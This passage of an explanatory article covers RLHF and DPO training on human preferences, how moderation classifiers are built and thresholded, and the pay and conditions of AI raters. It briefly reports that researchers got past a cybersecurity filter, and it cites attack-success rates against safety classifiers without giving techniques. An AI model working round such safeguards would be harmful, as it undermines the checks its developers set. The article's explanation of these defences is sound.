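The basic loss treats every downvote alike. A rater may reject one response because it helps with a fraud and another because it has one adjective too many, and each counts as one lost comparison. Meta changed this for Llama 2 by asking raters how strongly they preferred their choice and adding a margin, m:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

With a margin of one point, the chosen response must lead by one more point to reach the same loss. Meta used a large margin when the rater marked a response as significantly better and a smaller one when the two were close. Strong preferences therefore produce wider score gaps, which make the rejected response less likely in the finished chatbot.

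Meta also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Detailed bomb-making instructions may be very helpful to the person who asked, and a single score would have to balance that against the danger. During reinforcement learning, the software used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it, so the tags were important for applying the safety score to the others.

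In the safety comparisons, raters also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs the rater preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The pairs in the last group trained the reward model to score the less bad of two unsafe responses higher. Meta left out every pair in which a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed safer responses would also be better.

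In the worked example, Meta's rule would discard the 20% of votes for the harmful draft. With no votes on the other side, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap keeps widening until training ends. This should make the finished chatbot more cautious, but the gap no longer reflects how many raters disagreed.

The safety model picked the same response as the rater in 94% of the safety pairs where the rater had marked one as significantly better. Where the rater had been unsure, it agreed 55% of the time, barely better than chance. *Llama 2* argues that the clear cases matter most for improving the chatbot. That seems right for serious harms, but it is less reassuring for qualities such as tone, where many of the differences are small.

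All this took more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta collected them in weekly batches because training changes what the chatbot writes, and a reward model that learnt from earlier responses gets less accurate on newer ones. Each round therefore began with fresh comparisons of responses from the latest version. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat their steps, but took most of their comparisons from models that had been trained only on demonstrations.

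### Picking the best of several responses

A developer can use a reward model without PPO. Meta trained the early versions of Llama 2's chatbot by rejection sampling, in which the chatbot learns to imitate the best-scoring of several responses. Meta later used the same method for Llama 3.

In the fraud example, if the reward model always scores the safe response higher, a harmful response gets through only when every sample is harmful. The chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, with four samples and about 3% with ten. With ten samples, the chatbot therefore learns from responses that are nearly all safe. Training leaves the harmful drafts out of the examples to imitate but never penalizes them directly.

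A weakness of the method appeared in the third version, which became worse at writing rhyming lines after Meta trained it only on the best samples from the previous version. Adding the best samples from all the earlier versions helped. Later Meta combined the two methods, first fine-tuning on the selected responses and then applying PPO. Meta sampled responses only from the largest model and trained the smaller ones on those selected, so raters' judgements affected the smaller models only indirectly.

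### Learning from edits

When a developer uses an edited response as a demonstration, the model learns to imitate the corrected text, but nothing marks any deleted text as wrong.

An edit also implies a comparison, since the rater presumably thought the new version was better than the old one. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) takes this view and notes that the usual method requires a developer to hire people specifically to rank responses. Edits provide some of those rankings as a by-product of the corrections.

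The three ranked versions that Meta collected for Llama 3 give three comparisons. The edited response beats the chosen one, and both beat the rejected one. The edited and chosen versions might differ by only one sentence, in which case that sentence must explain the difference in rank. Comparing the practical advice with the lecture doesn't isolate anything so small, because almost every word is different.

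Some corrections came from automatic rules rather than raters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the early training data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. Because models had written most of the data, Meta used rules to remove or rebalance these, which was surely quicker than relying on raters' downvotes.

### Leaving out the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the chatbot on comparisons directly. They started from the formula for the end point of reinforcement learning and solved it for the score:

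r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The difficulty is Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

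loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)])

This formula contains only the probabilities that the chatbot now gives the two responses and those it gave them at the start, with no separate score. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is larger when the chatbot ranks the pair in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

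In the worked example, DPO would give the same probabilities as perfect reinforcement learning. With β = 0.5, the safe response rises from 30% to 87%, about 2.9 times its old probability, and the harmful one falls from 70% to 13%, about 0.18 times. The first ratio is 16 times the second, and 0.5 × ln 16 is ln 4, the gap that corresponds to 80% of raters preferring the safe response.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO. Meta tried both for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and chose DPO with a β of 0.1. DPO needed less computing power and did better, especially at following instructions.

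DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which raters may never have seen. Meta added a second term to the loss that rewards the chatbot for keeping the chosen response probable. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a response, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected text, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at the same time. Meta believed this conflict could make the chatbot repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

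DPO also can't learn from a response until someone has compared it with another, whereas a reward model can score new responses without further human comparisons. Meta kept a reward model for rejection sampling and trained it on all the available comparisons, but used only the latest batches for DPO. It went through the whole process six times.

### Which methods are still in use?

Developers in 2025 and 2026 have described the general methods more often than the details. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, says that developers typically train a base model further by combining fine-tuning on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. It also describes group relative policy optimisation, a newer algorithm that, unlike PPO, doesn't need a separate model to estimate the expected score.

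*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes how researchers trained reward models on human comparisons, then used them in reinforcement learning to improve a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had already fine-tuned. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts, rose from 62 to 87 with the English reward model, but only to 70 with the multilingual one. The starting model and the algorithm were the same in both cases, so the choice of comparisons made a large difference. Meta had preferred DPO, but these researchers used another algorithm, citing earlier results in which it beat both PPO and DPO.

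Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) both list instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the material used after pre-training. The inclusion of human-preference data shows that comparisons are still in use, but they could either train a reward model or be used directly in DPO. The reinforcement learning data may have little to do with raters, since a program can check many answers in mathematics and coding.

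Google also sells a version of the technique. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, customers supply prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and the model becomes more likely to produce the first kind of response and less likely to produce the second.

The public evidence for the more specific techniques is older. Meta described the separate safety score and the margins in its 2023 paper on Llama 2, and the ordering of edited, chosen and rejected responses in its 2024 paper on Llama 3.

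### Ratings that only measure a version

A developer may collect some ratings only to compare a new version with the old one or with a competitor's chatbot, not to train the model. For Llama 2, Meta had three raters compare responses to each of more than 4,000 prompts, and its largest model beat ChatGPT on 36% of them and tied on 31.5%. Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, Meta used it only for major versions and relied on its reward models' scores to choose between the many trial versions.

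Meta had trained the chatbot to raise those scores, so they were not independent. Meta therefore checked them against a second reward model, trained on other organisations' comparisons, and found no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. It also held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models on pairs they had not been trained on.

A rating used for measurement can still affect which version of a chatbot the public gets. If raters prefer version B to version A, the company may release B, even though the ratings didn't adjust either version's parameters. The same rating can be used for both measurement and training. When Meta collected new comparisons, it took responses from both the latest version and the previous one. Raters' choices showed which version was better, and Meta could then train the next version on those choices.

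Google has said that it uses its raters' work for measurement. In 2025, it said that ratings do not directly affect its "algorithms or models". An earlier statement, in Engadget's December 2024 article *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, mentioned only algorithms.

Read literally, this means that one rater's downvote does not make a Gemini response less likely in the way the worked example describes. But Google's own documents show that it does train Gemini on human preferences of some kind, which may come from other people or other tasks. The word "directly" may also explain the discrepancy, because in RLHF a rating changes the reward model, and only the reward model's scores change the chatbot. The statements don't settle which explanation is right, so a rater at GlobalLogic can't tell from them whether a particular comparison will become training data.

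Google similarly describes the ratings of its search results as a data point that, in aggregate, helps to measure its systems. In one year it ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments with raters, which contributed to more than 3,600 improvements. But Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that Google uses scores from about 16,000 contract raters to train its rankings as well as test them.

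## How do human labels become an automatic filter?

To build a content filter, people first label thousands of passages according to whether they belong in an unwanted category, as workers in Kenya did for OpenAI. The developer then trains a model to predict those labels and can run it on far more text than people could read.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the filter it then offered to software developers. The filter is no longer current, but the paper covers every step from the definitions to the final tests.

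### From a label to a score

OpenAI's training data included the sentence "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail." It was labeled "not hateful" because it mentions violence against a group but warns against such violence. Another sentence, which asked why all immigrants are repulsive, was labeled hateful. Raters need clear definitions to separate such cases consistently, so OpenAI divided three of its five categories into levels.

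| Category | Most severe | Less severe | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Involving minors | Acts that could be illegal; other erotic content | Medical text, sex education |
| Hate | Threats or calls for violence | Derogatory stereotypes | Neutral mentions of a group; hate speech quoted for comment |
| Violence | Extremely graphic | Threats or support for violence | Neutral descriptions in context |

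The other two categories were self-harm and harassment. The filter gave each text eight scores, one for each category and one for each entry in the "most severe" column.

Raters can't simply label whatever comes in, because most of it is harmless. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. A rater who read 10,000 random prompts would find about four of one and two of the other. There was also little public data on self-harm, so OpenAI had GPT-3 write the first examples from a template that specified the narrator, the type of text and a random word to include. It then improved the filter in a loop:

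1. Software took a large random sample of customers' text and masked personal information, and the current filter scored it.
2. The software picked some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain.
3. Raters labelled these texts, and OpenAI trained the next version on the larger collection.

In a test of this method, about 40% of the selected texts were unwanted, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at random. Raters reviewed the uncertain cases to produce training data, and their decisions came too late to affect what the original user saw.

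OpenAI also had to check the raters. A simple agreement rate is misleading, since a rater who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. In each category, auditors checked ten texts that raters had marked as unwanted and ten that the filter scored above 50%. To find older mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They audited a sample of the texts where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, raters relabelled all the disputed texts.

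The filter was a small GPT model with its last layer replaced, like a reward model, but with eight outputs between 0 and 1. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p if the label is "unwanted" and −log(1 − p) if it is "acceptable", where p is the score. If the sentence about jail is labelled "acceptable" for hate, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. Training reduces the loss, which moves the scores towards the raters' labels.

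Markov and colleagues evaluated the filter by precision and recall instead of reporting the percentage of texts it classified correctly. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted texts that the filter flags. They plotted precision against recall at every possible threshold and used the area under the curve as the filter's score. A perfect filter scores 1, while random guessing scores about the same as the share of unwanted text, which can be close to 0.

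The table gives the average scores on text from OpenAI's customers as the researchers added more training data.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled examples from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
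| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Raters' labels on customers' text made the largest difference in every row of the table, partly because the test text also came from customers and was usually much longer than the tweets and comments in public collections. The filter was still weak on harassment and graphic violence.

The results also depended on whose definitions the test used. On public text labelled under OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's filter scored 0.80 for hate and Google's Perspective scored 0.69. On a collection of comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, OpenAI's filter scored 0.93 for "toxic" text and Perspective scored 0.98, although OpenAI had no category that exactly matched "toxic".

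### Choosing a threshold

The developer still has to decide which scores are high enough to block a response. Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, 1,000 of them unwanted, and the filter catches 95% of the unwanted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 950 unwanted responses, misses 50 and blocks 9,990 acceptable ones. Fewer than 9% of the blocked responses are unwanted, because acceptable responses outnumber unwanted ones 999 to 1.

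This filter is right about 99.0% of the time. A filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a filter for rare content.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The top and bottom rows below use made-up but plausible rates for the same filter.

| Threshold | Unwanted, stopped | Unwanted, missed | Acceptable, blocked | Share of blocked responses that were unwanted |
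|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The best row depends on what the filter is for. Blocking 49,950 good responses to catch another 40 bad ones might be worth it if the bad ones contain instructions for a biological weapon, but not if they contain swear words.

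Anthropic made this kind of choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning it set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. The margin was larger than for any of its earlier models. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin for cybersecurity, but reported fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch.

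A developer can reduce both kinds of error with a better classifier, but running a large one on every conversation takes a lot of computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first screened every conversation with a classifier that needed less. It passed about 10% of them to a stronger classifier, which decided whether to block them. A flag from the first classifier didn't block anything, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in their test data without annoying many users.

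They based the second threshold on how many refusals they would accept, setting it so that the stronger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how well the system resisted attack. In a trial on Anthropic's live traffic, a later version flagged 0.05% of conversations. The company's 2025 system had a rate of 0.38%. Both systems screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these rates don't indicate how often a filter for hate or sexual content would make mistakes.

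### Filtering the training text

Developers can use a classifier to filter pre-training data, long before the chatbot has any users. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), they usually rely instead on simple rules, such as excluding particular web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits filters for unfair treatment. One filter is a list of sexual words that developers used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages. Another is a classifier that the makers of Dolma, a different training collection, trained on Jigsaw's comments. Labels that people gave to online comments can therefore affect which web pages a language model learns from.

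Filtering pre-training data may have a more lasting effect than downvotes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing harmful text from the pre-training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model's harmful abilities stayed suppressed through as many as 10,000 steps of further training designed to bring them back. According to the paper, several leading developers have reported filtering their own data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using automatic filters to remove sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and to strip sensitive personal information from all the pre-training text.

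A classifier that cleans training data can be slower than one that screens live conversations, because no user is waiting for the result. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests using a model with one billion parameters to screen live conversations and one with 27 billion to clean training data.

### Screening prompts and responses

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) explains that screening prompts and screening responses are separate tasks once a chatbot is in use. The prompt filter checks whether a request is unsafe, and the response filter checks whether a response is unsafe given the prompt.

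Checking the prompt prevents the model from writing anything harmful, but it also blocks requests that the chatbot would have handled well. For example, it might stop a request for a letter to trick a confused man into signing over a house, when the chatbot might have declined and offered help for the man. A prompt filter can also react to text the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations.

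A response filter checks what the model wrote, but people expect to read a response as it appears. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained a filter that gives a new score after every token. The score estimates whether the complete response will be harmful. The software stops the text as soon as the score passes the threshold, though the user may already have read the beginning.

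A response that looks harmless on its own can be harmful as an answer to a particular prompt, so a filter that checks only the response can miss it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt filter with one that also reads the response, in the context of the whole conversation. Two of 226,000 attacks on the new system succeeded, about half the rate for separate prompt and response filters, where 13 of 695,000 succeeded. With only two successes, the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

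### LaMDA's choice of responses

Google's LaMDA system generated several candidate responses, removed those with poor safety scores and sent the user the best remaining one (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*).

To train the safety classifier, crowdworkers in the United States held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, containing 48,000 turns. Some conversations were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics and some were attempts to provoke the model. Other crowdworkers then checked each response against a list of safety rules. A response counted as safe only if, for every rule, at least two of three raters said the response did not break it.

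The same model wrote the responses and classified them. Google fine-tuned it on conversations with the raters' verdicts attached, so that after writing a response it could predict the verdict. This was cheap, because the model had already processed the conversation and needed only a few more tokens. The software dropped every candidate whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the others by:

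3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the predicted probability that raters would describe the response that way. The heavier weight on sense made it harder for an interesting but nonsensical response to rank first. Google also used the classifiers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data down to 800,000 safe and good ones, then fine-tuned LaMDA on those.

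Crowdworkers then judged responses to 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. They rated 88.0% of the base model's responses as safe, and 94.6% after the training and filtering for safety and quality. The finished LaMDA, which could also look up facts, reached 95.2%. Making the base model almost 70 times larger had raised the safe share less than half as much, from 84.8% to 88.0%.

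The improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Thoppilan and colleagues added the filter together with the fine-tuning on selected dialogue. They also warn that most of their participants found common problems but not rare ones, so the test may have missed some serious failures.

### Why filters block harmless text

OpenAI's filter sometimes gave the phrase "all immigrants" a high hate score even with nothing after it. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and four, including the sentence about jail, were not. An earlier version of the filter also classified the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

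A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels. If people mention a group mostly to insult it in the training text, the classifier learns to treat the group's name as evidence of hate. These errors affect the people the filter should protect, because they have the most reason to mention their own identity. A filter for sexual content can similarly flag a question about contraception by mistake.

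Markov and colleagues tried to fix this with pairs of examples. They took templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. The pairs were meant to teach the filter to label a sentence hateful only when it contained both a group and an insult. The synthetic examples improved the filter's performance on hate but worsened it on graphic violence. The finished filter could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her".

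Sometimes the rules given to raters cause a filter to remove useful answers. LaMDA's safety rules listed advice about medical issues, drugs and hospitals among the things to avoid. A rater who followed them would have marked even accurate health advice as unsafe, and the classifier would have learnt to remove it.

Fable 5 had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter therefore also blocked questions from people who wanted to understand a symptom or a lab result, and a less capable model answered them instead.

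In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts, describing harmless uses in detail. It then made new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but didn't publish how many it missed. The filter still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its filters.

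### Who writes the training data now?

In 2022 OpenAI's largest experimental training set contained about 219,000 labelled examples, including 69,000 synthetic ones that researchers had made from templates and with language models. When they generated twice as much synthetic data as they had labelled data, and gave each example the label specified in the prompt, the filter got worse.

Three years later, Sharma and colleagues made model-written text the main source of labeled examples. They began with a "constitution", a set of rules listing harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, it listed buying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A model without safety training wrote prompts and responses for each topic, and software translated and rephrased them to create variations. Each example was labeled according to the rule used to generate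 it, so a person didn't have to read it before it was labeled.

People still wrote the rules, and contractors supplied a pool of harmless material to reduce false alarms. In automatic tests, the filters raised the share of attacks that failed from 14% to more than 95%. They also increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues likewise trained their filters on synthetic data, but reduced the computing needed with a small classifier that uses the chatbot's internal calculations instead of processing the text from scratch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added similar "activation classifiers" to detect cyber abuse in GPT-5.6.

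Other developers use different mixtures of training data. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language filters, reports that the makers of Granite Guardian combined human labels with synthetic data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter trained only on open-source and synthetic data, though open-source collections may contain labels that people made earlier. This filter can also apply categories it wasn't trained on. For a filter with a fixed list, such as OpenAI's from 2022, adding a category meant labelling more text and retraining.

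*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that text written by models tends to be grammatically uniform and more explicit than real requests, so a classifier trained on it may learn to recognise the style instead of the harm. HaloGuard's developers had the model copy the length, tone and vocabulary of realistic samples, and used the same style for harmful and harmless examples. They also had a model rewrite some of the results to sound more human.

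In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a developer's written policy directly to a text, without task-specific labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, or who care more about explanations than speed.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall at a single threshold) of 82.9% on the examples OpenAI published with its 2022 paper. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 79.8%. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than a model given only the policy.

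## Who are the raters, how many are there and how are they paid and managed?

Most raters don't work for the company whose chatbot they review. Google, for example, buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America.

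Raters hired through agencies seem to get lower pay and fewer benefits than those hired directly. Particle News, summarising a September 2025 article in Wired, reports that GlobalLogic's direct hires earned roughly $28 to $32 an hour, while agency workers earned $18 to $22. A Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "I don't get holiday pay, sick time, days off", and added that GlobalLogic's own employees did.

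Google routinely uses contract staff. They have made up most of the global workforce of Alphabet, its parent company, since 2018, according to Fortune (2025). Google usually answers complaints by saying that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers", as it told Alba (2023) for the Bloomberg article *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. It says that suppliers decide pay, benefits, hours and tasks. That may describe the contracts accurately, but Google decides which suppliers get the work and for how long.

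Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the research organisation SOMO, reports that US workers on Google's AI at Appen, another vendor, won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023, after complaints and organising. The next year Google ended the contract, which brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and Silva could not establish how many raters lost work. This doesn't prove that Google left because of the rise, but a rise is worth much less to raters if the client can end the contract a year later.

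A vendor can also lose a client for reasons unrelated to its raters. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. Google cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to keep its plans from Meta, and other clients followed. A month later, Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. The company told SOMO that there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

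Appen and Telus work like ordinary outsourcing companies, while Mercor and Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, run online platforms where people work as independent contractors, one project at a time. Independent contractors in the United States have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation, and several lawsuits now dispute whether raters are correctly classified as contractors.

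### Why there is no reliable total

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the work of about 40 raters and used hundreds of people to prepare ChatGPT. By September 2026 its projects could include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Some of the contractors in 2026 review other contractors' work, and Project Lily accounts for only hundreds of them.

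Bansal reported in The Guardian that GlobalLogic had 25 specialist raters, or "super raters", working on Google's AI in 2023 and later almost 2,000. After layoffs in 2025, it had about 1,500 raters in total. Because that total includes generalists, the number of specialists must have fallen by at least about a quarter. HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors said they had lost their jobs without warning in August alone.

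Vendors give much larger figures. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a Verge feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week, by the company's count. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Mercor's figure covers people who worked in a given week, while Scale AI's seems to cover everyone it could call on, which might include people who signed up but never got a task.

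These figures can't be added together. Mercor supplies contractors to OpenAI, so some of its 30,000 are probably also among OpenAI's 10,000. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data from home in Medellín, Colombia, works for five platforms and could appear in five companies' totals. The numbers also change from week to week as projects start and stop.

Developers rarely disclose which annotation services they use. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name theirs in 2025. Silva searched media reports, union statements and company publications instead, and found at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, since the business database Crunchbase shows almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling.

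AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate that the developers of large models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of workers, but say there is too little public data for an exact figure. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP article published by Dawn, mentions "millions of people" worldwide without citing a source. The larger estimate also covers a much wider range of jobs. One worker in the article, Ephantus Kanyugi in Kenya, spent days outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies, and others label pedestrians for self-driving cars. Neither estimate shows how many people review chatbot responses.

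### Who takes the job

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed online data workers from 30 countries, told AFP that they are generally between 18 and 30, mostly live in low-wage countries, and earn little for their level of education. Many raters in the United States also seem to earn little for their education, as vendors there have recruited people with master's degrees and doctorates.

Many of these people wanted a different job. Darius Osborne, a former newsroom intern who had won scholarships at Howard University, could not find an entry-level reporting job and became a data labelling analyst for Meta, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Dzieza interviewed a reality television writer whose former employer had started drafting episodes with ChatGPT, and a graphic designer who had lost 85% of her work. The designer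 blamed generative AI for the loss, and the only job adverts she then found that matched her skills were for training it.

Some raters have full-time jobs and rate responses in the evenings, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Others are students and researchers. Handshake, a careers network for universities, recruited more than 1,000 trainers in six months for what it called the top five AI laboratories, according to Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, a summary of a 2025 Bloomberg article. Cuts in US federal research funding and a weak entry-level job market helped Handshake recruit them.

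Vendors want specialists because models have improved. Someone who knows little chemistry can tell whether a chatbot is polite, but probably not whether it describes a reaction correctly. Specialists don't always get specialist work, though. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then given nearly all of them the same tasks as everyone else.

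### Advertised pay

In 2023, US raters working on Google's Bard chatbot (later renamed Gemini) could earn as little as $14 an hour, according to Alba. Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI had earned about $2 an hour. Fuentes gets between five and 25 US cents per task. To match the lowest-paid Bard raters, she would have to finish 56 tasks an hour at 25 cents each, or 280 at five cents each.

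Skill alone doesn't explain these differences. Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, surveyed online workers around the world and found worse conditions in poorer countries, even among people who did the same tasks for the same client equally well. It has also assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list. All four scored below five out of ten, only two guaranteed the local minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage.

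Scale AI called Fairwork's method "overly subjective in key areas" and says its pay meets or exceeds local minimum wages. But AFP reports that Scale AI's platform Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. The two claims can't both be true of the same tasks, and there is no way to know how common the one-cent tasks are without Scale AI's payment records. Appen told SOMO that its new rates give all its workers at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage.

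Experts can earn far more. The job board AITraining.jobs collects the hourly rates that platforms advertise, and on 4 December 2026 it found 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. The table, based on *The AI Training Rate Card* from the same site, gives each field's median rate on the platforms that offered the most and the least.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
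| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Red teaming and AI safety, US residents only | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) |

Some of these gaps probably exist because platforms recruit in different countries, but pay also varies widely among jobs open to US residents. In a broader category of law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered US residents a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners offered $24. The work may differ too, since one platform's "finance" job could be for an investment banker and another's for a bookkeeper.

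Very few people are offered the highest rates. Surge AI has offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour for their expertise, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, another summary of a Bloomberg report. An advert for such work counts as one role on a job board, however much work it leads to.

Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, citing Bloomberg, puts Mercor's total payments at more than $2 million a day. If Mercor pays that much seven days a week and has 30,000 people working, they earn an average of about $470 a week each, which is a little over nine hours of work at $50 an hour. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month from such work. A few people earning that much would pull up the average, so many of the others must earn less than $470 a week.

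### What raters actually earn

The most detailed figures on US earnings come from the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two organizations surveyed 160 people who worked for 28 vendors, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks.

The survey did not use a random sample, and the organisations that produced it also campaign for the workers it covered. The form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed one aim as helping organisations "working to build worker power". The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) names itself, its parent union and TechEquity as the report's producers. People who had complaints or already knew the union had more reason to respond. The sample also included search raters and other data workers who may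 never have reviewed a chatbot's responses. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people, not American raters in general, but the answers do show that certain practices exist at several large vendors.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week. The report's estimate of $22,620 a year assumes 52 such weeks, which seems optimistic given how often projects stop. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance, mostly for food and medical care.

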